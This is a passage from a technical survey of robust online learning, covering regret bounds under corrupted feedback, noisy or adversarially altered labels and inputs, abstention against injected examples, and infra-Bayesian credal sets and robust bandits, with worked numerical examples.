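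Barik and colleagues compare the learner with a moving comparator, each clean round's own best point. If V is the total distance that these best points move, the inlier regret on a bounded domain is of order √(VT) + k, plus a term of order √T when V is small. The learner does not need to know k, but the step size in the theorem depends on V and T. The constant in front of k grows with how far the adversary can move a round's best point. For an unbounded domain, Barik and colleagues combine many copies of the algorithm with different step sizes and domain widths to get a bound of order √(VT) + V + √(T log T) + k.

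The guarantee is informative only if the best points move slowly. In linear regression, each data point has its own best fit, so V and the bound normally grow in proportion to T. If the best point never moves, the bound is of order √T + k, whereas the top-k filter with known k achieves ln T + k for strongly convex losses.

Barik and colleagues tested LEARN on linear regression with 100 coefficients over 100,000 rounds and on two-dimensional classification over 10,000 rounds. They compared it with plain gradient descent and with the top-k filter, setting k either to the true number of outliers or 25 per cent too low. Without outliers, LEARN had clearly higher regret than the others because its first steps were small, but its regret then levelled off. Its regret stayed roughly the same as the number of outliers rose to T^(2/3), about 2,150 in the regression and 460 in the classification, while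 the other methods became much worse. With a quarter of the rounds corrupted, regret kept rising under every method.

These experiments did not test outliers of unlimited size. In the regression, the corrupted responses were random numbers between 0 and 1, well within the range of the genuine ones, and in the classification problem the adversary only reversed labels. Such data produce few unusually long gradients for a filter to detect. The experiments do suggest that weighting by loss can help against errors of ordinary size, although the theorem does not explain the regression results, since V was large there.

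### Many small errors

For curved losses, small errors spread over many rounds can be almost harmless. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) studies a learner that averages the numerical predictions of N experts. The losses are μ-strongly convex in the prediction, and an adversary adds an error cₜ to the derivative the learner observes in round t.

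Let d be the difference between the learner's prediction and the best expert's. The error can add at most |cₜd| to the regret of the round, and

|cₜd| ≤ cₜ²/μ + μd²/4.

The curvature of the loss lowers the usual upper bound on a round's regret by μd²/2. Part of this reduction cancels the second term above, and the rest is enough for the learner's ordinary analysis. The clean regret is therefore at most

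8M² ln N/μ + Σₜ cₜ²/μ,

where M is a known upper limit on the size of the corrupted derivatives and on the differences between predictions. Only the squares of the errors add up, and the data need not be random.

With squared error (μ = 2), ten experts, and predictions and outcomes between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds adds only 0.5 to a bound of about 148. A single error of 100 has the same total size, but it adds 5,000 and also raises M to about 100, which increases the first term to about 92,000. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove a similar bound for linear regression, where the first term is of order d ln T for d coefficients. In both settings, the learner still needs a filter if the data may contain a few enormous errors.

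## Wrong labels and altered inputs in online classification

In each round of online classification, the learner sees an input, predicts its label, 0 or 1, and then sees the label. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives every possible input a label. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a correct one has a loss of 0, so no single round can add more than 1 to the total loss. However, an adversary may be able to force a mistake in every round, even if all the labels are correct.

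### The Littlestone dimension

The threshold rule with threshold θ labels an input x as 1 if x is at least θ, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels follow one of 1,001 such rules, with thresholds 0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1. The adversary picks an input that splits the remaining thresholds as evenly as possible, waits for the prediction and then announces the opposite label. The number of thresholds that fit all the labels so far falls from 1,001 to at least 500, then 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so the adversary can force nine mistakes. A learner that predicts with the majority of the remaining rules never makes ten, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them and 1,001 is less than 2¹⁰.

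A mistake tree describes this kind of strategy for any class of hypotheses. Each node holds an input and has two branches, one for label 0 and one for label 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some hypothesis gives each input on the path the label of the branch that the path follows from it. The Littlestone dimension L, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s, is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

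An adversary can force L mistakes by moving down such a tree and taking the branch that the learner did not predict. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than L mistakes on realizable data. It keeps the hypotheses that fit all the labels so far, splits them by the label they give the new input, and predicts the label whose group has the higher dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension L, because joining their trees under the new input would produce a shattered tree of depth L + 1. A mistake leaves the learner with the group whose dimension is no higher than the other's, so that dimension must be below L. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and L is the best possible mistake bound for a learner that predicts without randomness.

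If θ can be any real number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep halving the interval of possible thresholds forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Randomizing its predictions helps the learner only a little, because if the adversary picks each label by a fair coin flip, any learner is wrong half the time on average, and some threshold still fits every label.

Random inputs are far easier. If they are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the learner can be wrong in round t only if the new input is the closest so far to the threshold on its side. At most two of the first t inputs are the closest on their side, so this has probability at most 2/t, and the learner makes at most 28 mistakes on average in a million rounds. For random inputs, the relevant measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every combination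 of labels. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold rule gives the smaller of two inputs label 1 and the larger one label 0.

### Labels chosen by an adversary

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2009 that a finite Littlestone dimension is also enough to keep regret low in the agnostic case. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) gives their regret bound as √(2LT ln(eT/L)).

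Because the class may be infinite, the learner runs Hedge over a finite set of experts, one for each set of at most L rounds. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm, reverses its prediction in the chosen rounds, and updates the algorithm as if the expert's own predictions were the true labels. For any hypothesis h, the algorithm would make at most L mistakes on labels generated by h, so the expert that reverses exactly the mistaken predictions matches h in every round. There are at most (eT/L)^L experts, and Hedge competes with the best of them.

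Infinitely many rules label one real number as 1 and everything else as 0, but the Littlestone dimension of this class is only 1, because the first mistake of a learner that has always predicted 0 identifies the special number. Over 10,000 rounds, this construction needs 10,001 experts, and Hedge's regret is at most 215.

The adversary can force regret of order √(LT) by dividing the game into L blocks. In each block it repeats the input at one node of a shattered tree with coin-flip labels, then follows the branch of the more common label. Each block adds about 0.4√(T/L) to the regret, for a total of about 0.4√(LT), or 40 in the example. Alon and colleagues removed the logarithm from the upper bound in 2021, so later work can improve only the constant. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cites √(LT) as the optimal order.

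### Labels flipped at random

The agnostic bound counts mistakes against the observed labels. If some of these are wrong, a user may care more about mistakes against the true ones. Suppose a hypothesis in a finite class of size N determines the true labels, and random noise flips each label independently with probability at most q, where q is below one half and known to the learner. An adversary still chooses the inputs. The expected number of mistakes against the true labels is then at most

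ln N / (1 − 2√(q(1 − q))),

for every horizon. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Robust Online Classification*, attribute this result to Ben-David and colleagues' 2009 paper and describe the original proof as a somewhat involved induction.

A version of Hedge gives a shorter proof. With q = 0.2, the learner halves a hypothesis's weight whenever the hypothesis disagrees with the observed label, and predicts with a hypothesis drawn according to the weights. Take a hypothesis that is wrong about the current input. A correct label halves its weight relative to the true hypothesis, and a flipped label doubles it. If the flip rate is exactly 0.2, the average factor is

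0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8,

and a lower flip rate makes it smaller. On average, at least a fifth of the weight on mistaken hypotheses disappears. The probability of a mistake is the share of weight on these hypotheses, so a round with mistake probability p lowers the logarithm of the total relative weight by at least 0.2p on average. That logarithm starts at ln N and cannot fall below zero, because the true hypothesis always counts as 1. The mistake probabilities therefore add up to at most ln N/0.2 on average.

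For the 1,001 thresholds, the bound is 35 mistakes, even though about 2,000 of the labels in 10,000 rounds are false. It rises to 342 at q = 0.4 and 1,378 at q = 0.45.

An adversary that chooses which 2,000 labels to flip can do much more damage. As in the earlier example with swapped rewards, it can hide which of two hypotheses is true. It concentrates its flips in the first 4,000 rounds, showing an input on which the hypotheses disagree and flipping half the labels at random. This removes the true label's majority, so any learner makes 2,000 mistakes on average. With independent flips at a rate of 0.2, the bound for two hypotheses is 3.5, because the true label keeps its majority and the learner soon recognises it.

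Wu and colleagues extend the analysis to other kinds of noise. For each input and true label, they allow a set of possible distributions for the observed label, and an adversary picks one in each round. Let γ be the smallest squared distance between a distribution allowed for label 0 and one allowed for label 1. The learner forecasts the distribution of the observed label and predicts the true label whose allowed distributions are closer to the forecast. Each mistake adds at least γ/4 to the forecasts' expected regret under squared error, and no round lowers it. Under squared error, this regret can be kept to at most 4 ln N for any T, so the learner makes at most 16 ln N/γ mistakes. This result is more general but has worse constants. For independent flips at q = 0.2, the bound is 154 mistakes instead of 35.

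When the observed labels can take many values, a better measure of the difficulty is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², where p and q are now two distributions. With γ measured this way, Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound of order (ln N)²/γ and a lower bound of order ln N/γ for some classes. They left open the gap of ln N between these bounds for general noise.

These bounds hold only if the flip rates stay below one half by a fixed margin. If the rates can approach one half, but for every r at most a share of order r of the rounds have a rate within r of one half, the number of mistakes is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The learner does not need to know the individual rates, but they must not depend on the observed labels.

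A learner can use the same experts as before for infinite classes of finite Littlestone dimension. For the rules with one special number, a learner with 10,001 experts makes at most 46 mistakes in 10,000 rounds when the flip rate is 0.2. In general, Wu and colleagues show that the number of mistakes grows as L ln T/(1 − 2q)², compared with a regret of √(LT) for adversarial labels.

Noise is sometimes added deliberately to protect privacy. In randomized response, each person flips their own answer with a known probability before reporting it. A common privacy standard requires a flip rate of 1/(e^ε + 1), where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the rate is 0.27 and the bound for the 1,001 thresholds is 61 mistakes. For small ε, the bound grows as 1/ε².

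### Inputs altered before the learner sees them

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studies an adversary that alters the inputs. Each clean input x has a set U(x) of permitted alterations. In each round:

1. The adversary shows the learner an altered input z.
2. The learner predicts a label.
3. The adversary reveals a clean input x, with z in U(x), and its label y.

The learner's loss is 1 if its prediction differs from y. The comparator's loss is 1 if it mislabels any point in U(x), even one the adversary did not use. In the realizable case, some hypothesis labels every point of every U(x) correctly.

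Many clean inputs could have produced the same z, and the learner does not know which one the adversary will reveal. Ashkezari first considers an easier game in which the adversary names two candidates, x₀ with label 0 and x₁ with label 1, whose sets U(x₀) and U(x₁) overlap. The learner only has to choose between them. Each node of a mistake tree for this game contains such a pair. A class shatters a tree if, for every path, some hypothesis gives the correct label to all permitted alterations of the inputs revealed along it. The adversarial Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree. The Standard Optimal Algorithm also works in the two-candidate game, so this dimension is exactly the game's best mistake bound.

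A learner for the two-candidate game can also play the original one. Given z, it lists every clean input that could have produced z and that some remaining hypothesis labels robustly, meaning correctly on all permitted alterations. It then pairs each candidate for label 0 with each candidate for label 1 and picks one from each pair, as in the two-candidate game. If it picks some candidate in every pair containing it, it predicts that candidate's label, and otherwise it predicts 1. Two candidates with opposite labels cannot both be picked every time, because they are also paired with each other. So if the prediction is wrong, the learner must have rejected the revealed clean input in at least one pair. It trains on that pair, which counts as one mistake in the two-candidate game. The original game therefore has the same mistake bound, the adversarial Littlestone dimension.

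### What the comparator pays for

The adversarial dimension never exceeds the ordinary Littlestone dimension. Given any tree that the class shatters in the two-candidate game, we can replace the pair at each node with a point z in both U(x₀) and U(x₁). A hypothesis that labels all of U(x₀) as 0 also labels z as 0, and the same holds for x₁ and label 1. The class therefore shatters an ordinary mistake tree of the same depth.

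Alterations therefore never raise the realizable mistake bound, but only because the comparator's loss is computed under the worst alteration of each input. Suppose the adversary can move inputs by up to 0.01. In every round, it shows z = 0.5 and then reveals, at random, either 0.495 with label 0 or 0.505 with label 1. The threshold 0.5 classifies every clean input correctly, but the learner always sees the same z and is wrong in about half the rounds, so regret computed on the clean inputs would be about T/2. Under Ashkezari's definition, the threshold 0.5 has a loss of 1 in every round, because an alteration of 0.01 could always push the input across it. When alterations are large compared with the distance between the two classes, even the best comparator has a high loss, so a learner with low regret can still make many mistakes.

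The same argument gives a simple alternative to Ashkezari's algorithm, which is to treat z as an ordinary input and ignore x and U. A hypothesis's loss on z is never higher than the loss that Ashkezari assigns to it, so the ordinary bounds of L mistakes and √(LT) regret still apply. Ashkezari's algorithm is worthwhile when the adversarial dimension is much smaller than L. The next table shows that this depends on how the inputs are altered. In all three cases the thresholds can be any number between 0 and 1, so L is infinite.

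| What the learner sees | Permitted alterations | Mistakes an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Up to 0.01 in either direction | Unlimited |
| Altered input | Any point in the same cell of width 0.001 | 9 |
| Clean input | Up to 0.01 in either direction, counted only for the comparator | 5 |

In the first case, the adversary shows the learner the midpoint z of the remaining interval of thresholds. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary reveals z + 0.01 with label 1, and otherwise z − 0.01 with label 0. Half the interval remains whichever label the learner predicts, so the attack on unaltered inputs still works. In the second case, a threshold inside a cell cannot label that cell robustly, so only thresholds at the 1,001 cell boundaries matter and the dimension is 9, as for the grid.

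Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, had already analysed the setting of the third case, in which the learner sees the clean input. Each revealed label then rules out half of the remaining thresholds plus a stretch 0.02 wide, and after five mistakes the remaining interval is too short for an adversary to force another. For the agnostic case, they also proved a regret bound for a learner that replaces each input with the nearest of a fixed set of points and runs Hedge over the ways the class can label those points. The points are chosen so that an alteration of any input can reach at least one of them. For thresholds and alterations of 0.01, 50 points are enough, thresholds can label them in 51 ways, and the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 140. In general, with C such points and a class of VC dimension d, the bound is √(dT ln(eC/d)),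 and for some classes no learner can achieve regret of a lower order. Montasser and colleagues leave efficient computation to future work.

For altered inputs in the agnostic case, Ashkezari proves an upper bound of order √(DT ln T) and a lower bound of order √(DT), where D is the adversarial dimension. The proof follows *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) in creating, for each set of at most D rounds, one expert that learns only from those rounds. Ashkezari leaves open whether the factor of √(ln T) between the bounds can be removed. The simple alternative removes it if D and L are of the same order.

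The learner also may not know which alterations the adversary can make. Ashkezari assumes that the true rule is one of M candidates and runs a copy of the learner for each. If D* is the largest adversarial dimension under any candidate, the expected number of mistakes in the realizable case is at most D* plus terms of order √(D* ln M) and ln M. This bound is useless if D* is infinite. A second method follows the majority of the copies, discards any copy that makes a mistake, and starts again with all M when none are left. Each restart requires a mistake by the copy that uses the true rule, so the total number of mistakes is of order (D + 1) log M, where D is the dimension under the true rule. If the true rule is the one with cells of width 0.001 and there are 16 candidates, (D + 1) log M is about 40, even if another candidate has infinite dimension.

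### Adversaries that cannot aim precisely

The attack on real-valued thresholds works only if the adversary can place inputs in an interval that halves each time. In smoothed online learning, the adversary instead chooses a probability distribution in each round, and the input is drawn at random from it. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) defines a distribution as σ-smooth if the probability of any region is at most 1/σ times the region's share of the input space. At σ = 1 the distribution must be uniform, and as σ approaches zero the adversary can place inputs almost freely.

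With σ = 0.01, an input falls in a given interval of length 0.000001 with probability at most 0.0001. The learner can therefore run Hedge over a grid of about a million thresholds with this spacing. Any other threshold disagrees with a neighbouring grid point only on inputs that fall between the two, and on average there is at most one such input in 10,000 rounds. Hedge's regret over the grid is at most 263. The best threshold in hindsight may lie in a gap that received more inputs than average, so a full proof must bound this excess for all gaps at once.

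That step is harder if the adversary reacts to earlier inputs. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains why the usual argument fails here, and *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) solves the problem by comparing the adversary's inputs with a larger collection of independent uniform draws. For a class of VC dimension d, the regret is of order √(dT ln(T/(dσ))), up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. For some classes, regret of order √(dT ln(1/(dσ))) is unavoidable. The smoothness parameter σ appears only inside a logarithm, so even a slight limit on how precisely the adversary can choose inputs replaces the infinite Littlestone dimension with the VC dimension in the regret bound.

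The first algorithms with VC-based guarantees were computationally inefficient, according to *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022). Later ones call a standard optimization routine. Wu and colleagues prove that when inputs are smooth and labels are flipped at random at rate q, the number of mistakes against the true labels is of order d ln(T/σ)/(1 − 2q)².

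### Permission to abstain

A learner that is allowed to abstain can avoid mistakes that an adversary would otherwise force. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel and Hanneke, 2023) studies a model in which clean inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of other inputs. All labels are correct, including those of inserted inputs, and the learner never finds out which inputs were clean. Its error is the number of mistakes on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on clean inputs, so abstaining on an inserted input adds nothing.

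Abstentions on inserted inputs must carry no penalty if the learner is to handle an infinite dimension L. If every abstention has a fixed penalty c below one half, the regret bound in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* is L ln(eT/L)/(2(1 − 2c)), which still depends on L. Abstaining at a fixed penalty does help when L is finite, because it adds less expected loss than guessing when the experts are evenly split. For L = 1, c = 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 26, compared with 215 without abstention.

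Real-valued thresholds become learnable when the learner can abstain without penalty and knows the distribution of clean inputs. Suppose the clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and let p be the length of the interval in which the true threshold may still lie. The learner chooses a constant β and tracks 1 + βp. For each new input, it computes what this value would become under each possible label. If both results exceed three quarters of the current value, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger result.

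A mistake then cuts the quantity by at least a quarter. Since the quantity starts at 1 + β and cannot fall below 1, the learner makes at most ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. Both results can exceed three quarters only if p is below 1/β, so the probability of abstaining on a clean input is also below 1/β. With β = T = 10,000, the learner makes at most 32 mistakes and on average abstains on fewer than one clean input, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

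*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any class of VC dimension d. It replaces p with the probabilities that the remaining hypotheses can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way, for k = 1, …, d, each weighted by β^k. The learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and on average abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs. Goel and Hanneke's earlier algorithm reduced these probabilities one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives that algorithm's bounds as d² log T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions. For d = 10 and T = 10,000 rounds, the new method with β = T lowers the bounds from about 920 mistakes and 60 abstentions to about 320 and 2.

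If the clean distribution is unknown, the learner cannot tell how often clean inputs fall where the remaining hypotheses disagree. Past data are unreliable because the adversary may have inserted most of them. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d, provided the adversary fixes all its insertions before the game. When the learner balances mistakes against abstentions on clean inputs, both are of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d.

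Blanchard and colleagues improved this to T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, up to constants, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. In a million rounds with d = 1, the two bounds are equal at α = 1/2, and the rate falls from about 32,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can do better in general, because for every α some class forces either the mistakes or the clean abstentions to reach this order. A learner that knows the clean distribution can do much better, with only about d ln T mistakes and two clean abstentions. Almost the same guarantee holds if the learner never sees the label of an input on which it abstained, as when a content filter refers a post to a human and gets no report back.

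Adversaries that react to the learner's decisions are harder to handle, and the known guarantees for an unknown distribution cover only classes with additional structure. For linear classifiers with p features, Blanchard and colleagues prove a mistake bound of order T^α + p⁵(ln T)⁵. With two features and a million rounds, the second term is about 16 million, ignoring constants. This exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound describes how mistakes grow with T but gives no useful limit at that horizon. Yu and Blanchard asked whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such adversaries, and the later paper does not settle this.

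## Beliefs as sets of probability distributions

A Bayesian learner forecasts almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class, which is little help if every hypothesis is badly wrong. Exp3 needs no hypotheses, but its regret grows with the number of arms, so it guarantees nothing when there are infinitely many. A learner can instead use hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Each one specifies what is regular, such as the total traffic in a city, and leaves everything else to an adversary, traditionally called nature. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can be true even when the learner cannot write down the true distribution.

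### Why a single prior struggles

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. The learner's forecasts then eventually become accurate for the events it goes on to observe, whereas without a grain of truth they may never do so.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a research programme called infra-Bayesianism, illustrates this with a coin. A learner that initially considers all fixed biases equally likely forecasts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). Suppose the coin produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 tosses, 21 have been heads, so the learner forecasts heads with probability 2/3, just before 32 tails in a row. After those tails, it forecasts tails with probability about 2/3, just before 64 heads. The learner's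 log-loss regret against every fixed bias stays small, but no fixed bias predicts this sequence well.

A complete hypothesis can also lose posterior weight because of the part it gets wrong. Suppose odd-numbered tosses always land heads, while even-numbered ones follow a pattern too complicated for the learner and land heads 90 per cent of the time. Under hypothesis F, odd tosses are certain to land heads and even ones are fair. Under hypothesis G, every toss lands heads with probability 0.95. The average log loss for each pair of tosses is 0.69 for F and 0.40 for G, so the posterior soon favours G, although F is exactly right about odd tosses. A learner that trusts G would refuse to pay 0.97 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next odd toss lands heads, missing a certain gain. A generalized posterior with a lower learning rate would still move towards G, but more slowly. The partial hypothesis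 "odd tosses land heads, and even tosses can do anything" is true, and a learner that held it would buy the ticket.

Adding a better hypothesis would repair this example, but partial hypotheses are meant for cases where no better one is available. Infra-Bayesianism developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Its proponents argue that none of an AI system's hypotheses can describe the world exactly, because the world contains the system itself, along with people and other systems at least as complex. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an example from game theory. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against the whole class may itself lie outside it. At least one of them then faces a strategy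 they had ruled out. Kosoy and Pathak regard efficient learning without a complete true hypothesis as crucial to alignment and call their result a small step towards it.

In a comment on the introductory post, a reader objects that a learner can identify a rule without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown rule assigns to each network either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both numbers are hard to compute in general, but a single query about a fully connected network of n points reveals the rule, because the answer is n under the first and 1 under the second. A respondent grants the point but calls such cases contrived, and considers it extremely implausible that a class anyone could specify in practice would both be learnable and contain an exact description of the universe.

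### Credal sets and worst-case expectation

A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. The worst-case expectation of a reward is its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, and the learner chooses the action with the highest worst-case expectation. Requiring the set to be closed and convex loses no generality. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions is a weighted average of their expected rewards, so adding mixtures to a set never lowers the minimum.

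*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn but would pay less for a bet on the unknown mix. A single probability q of drawing red from the unknown urn cannot explain this. The bets on red and black would be worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to $100, so they could not both be worth less than $50. With a credal set in which q ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the unknown urn is worth $40 under the rule.

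Randomizing never improves on the best fixed action under a single prior, but it can improve the worst case over a set of priors. A learner that picks the colour by flipping a fair coin wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so a bet with a free choice of colour is worth $50.

The introductory post illustrates the worst-case rule with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega asks one of them, and the learner can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer expects to gain at least 5 cents on average, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers, foresees his bets and asks a question he would get wrong if there is one. He wins only when he would have answered both correctly, which has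 probability 1/4, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. If the learner's credal set contains every way in which Omega's choice could depend on the answers, each bet has a negative worst-case expectation, so the learner declines.

The game is a reason not to rely on a fixed belief about how Omega chooses, but it does not show that a learner needs credal sets to avoid the loss. In repeated play, Exp3 would also learn that declining is best, after losing an amount of order √T.

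### Regret against the worst-case value

In a robust bandit, which Kosoy originally called an imprecise bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. Nature picks any distribution from the true credal set for that arm. Its choice can depend on the arm and on everything that happened before.
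3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

Nature can act adversarially in every round, but only within the set of distributions, whereas an attacker with corruption level C is limited in total corruption over all rounds.

Let V be the worst-case value under the true hypothesis, which is the highest worst-case expectation of any arm. Regret is then

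T × V − the learner's expected total reward.

Suppose arm A's mean reward may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and arm B's is 0.5. A guarantees only 0.4, so V is 0.5, the mean reward from B. The table compares regret measured against V with regret in hindsight over 1,000 rounds, ignoring noise.

| Learner plays | Mean reward nature sets for A | Regret against V | Regret in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
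| A | 0.8 | −300 | 0 |
| A | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 300 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has negative regret because the learner received more reward than the worst case nature could have chosen. In the third row the learner missed 300 units of reward, but it has no regret against V because it could not have guaranteed more than 0.5 per round.

Regret in hindsight is at least as large as regret against V, because the arm that secures V would have earned at least V per round on average. When there are few arms, the learner can therefore run Exp3, which needs no hypotheses about credal sets, and get a bound of order √(NT) for N arms and T rounds under both definitions.

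The two definitions give different results when there are many arms. Suppose the arms are all the numbers between 0 and 1 and each guarantees a reward of 0.5, but one arm, which nature chooses secretly at random, gives a reward of 1. No learner can expect to find that arm, so hindsight regret is about T/2, while regret against V is zero. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a less artificial case from reinforcement learning, where the learner acts in episodes of several steps. For one family of problems, hindsight regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. This impossibility result does not apply to regret against the worst-case value.

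Kosoy illustrates a practical use with a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents take a steady number of leisure trips on average, but how these divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights. A small change in the lights could make many drivers switch, so the learner cannot guarantee low hindsight regret over all possible settings. The hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not how they are divided. In the worst case, everyone takes the route with the longer expected wait at red lights, and the learner is compared with the setting that minimizes the total wait in that case. Her algorithm has regret of order √T here, up to logarithmic factors.

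Kosoy and Pathak point out that the smoothed adversaries in online classification also choose from a credal set. In that setting, however, the learner knows the set, and regret is measured in hindsight.

### Conditioning every distribution

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, as Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability does. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) examines when this agrees with the worst-case rule.

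An observation can make the learner less certain about another event, whatever the learner observes. This effect is called dilation. In an example of Walley's, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is one-half. After the first toss, whichever way it lands, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

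In another of Ellsberg's urn examples, conditioning can make the learner abandon a plan. The urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball and tells the learner whether it is yellow. If it is, the learner wins a prize. If not, the learner bets on red or black and wins the same prize if the bet is right. The chances of winning are monotonic in the number of black balls, so only the two extreme mixes matter.

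| Mix | Red, given not yellow | Black, given not yellow | Whole plan with a bet on red | Whole plan with a bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 black, 60 yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 black, 0 yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on black if the ball is not yellow. This plan wins on black and yellow, which together always make up 60 of the 90 balls. When told that the ball is not yellow, a learner that conditions every distribution on this finds that red has at least a 1/3 probability of winning, while black may have none, so it bets on red. If it can randomize, it chooses between the two with a fair coin, which guarantees a 1/2 probability of winning but still departs from the plan. Grünwald and Halpern call such a reversal time inconsistency, which cannot happen with a single distribution.

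### Remembering the case that did not happen

Conditioning discards two facts that the plan relied on: how probable each mix made the announcement, and what the learner would have won on yellow. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described an update in 1993 that retains them, and infra-Bayesianism adopts an equivalent rule. For each distribution in the set, the learner keeps

- the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to 1
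- the expected reward from the outcomes that have been ruled out, as a constant.

With no black balls in the urn, the constant is 2/3 and the remaining probabilities are 1/3 for red and 0 for black. With 60 black balls, the constant is 0 and the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Adding the constant to the chance of winning the bet gives the last two columns of the table, so the learner still bets on black.

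A drawback is that the best action now depends on the prize for an outcome that did not happen. If yellow had carried no prize, both constants would be zero, betting on red would guarantee 1/3 and betting on black would guarantee nothing, so the learner would bet on red after the same announcement. The updated belief is also no longer a credal set in general, because each distribution has become a list of probabilities that can sum to less than 1, together with a constant.

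### Whether consistency is worth having

The main argument for consistency is that a learner without it works against itself. Before the draw, the learner in the example foresees that it will switch away from black unless it commits, so it would give up as much as a third of the prize to commit itself. Consistency also suits the study of regret, which is measured over a whole course of action from the standpoint of the first round. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lists an update that keeps plans consistent as the first thing its theory should provide.

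One objection is that the yellow prize is irrelevant once the learner knows the ball is not yellow, so the learner need not follow its earlier plan. This objection is strongest when the learner has since found a mistake in its earlier reasoning. The consistent rule also needs more memory, because the learner must keep track of rewards in cases it has already ruled out.

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the right choice depends on when the opponent in the game fixes the distribution. If the opponent must fix it before the observation, as with an urn filled before the draw, the best plan made in advance is optimal, and conditioning may not be. If the opponent can choose it after seeing the observation, conditioning is optimal.

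They also give a condition under which the conflict disappears. A set is rectangular if any probabilities it allows for the observation can be combined with any conditional distributions it allows. If every distribution in a rectangular set gives each possible observation a positive probability, a decision is optimal before the observation exactly when it is optimal afterwards. The urn's set is not rectangular, because the known share of red balls restricts which probabilities for the observation can be combined with which conditional distributions. Making it rectangular would require adding distributions in which red has a probability as low as 1/9, which discards the knowledge that a third of the balls are red.

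In a robust bandit with a known hypothesis, nature makes a new choice in every round, so the set of possible histories is rectangular and both updates recommend the same actions. Their recommendations can differ only when the learner does not know which hypothesis is true. The algorithms behind the following regret bounds use confidence sets or running estimates instead of either update, so their guarantees do not depend on the choice between the two.

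### Bounds for linear problems

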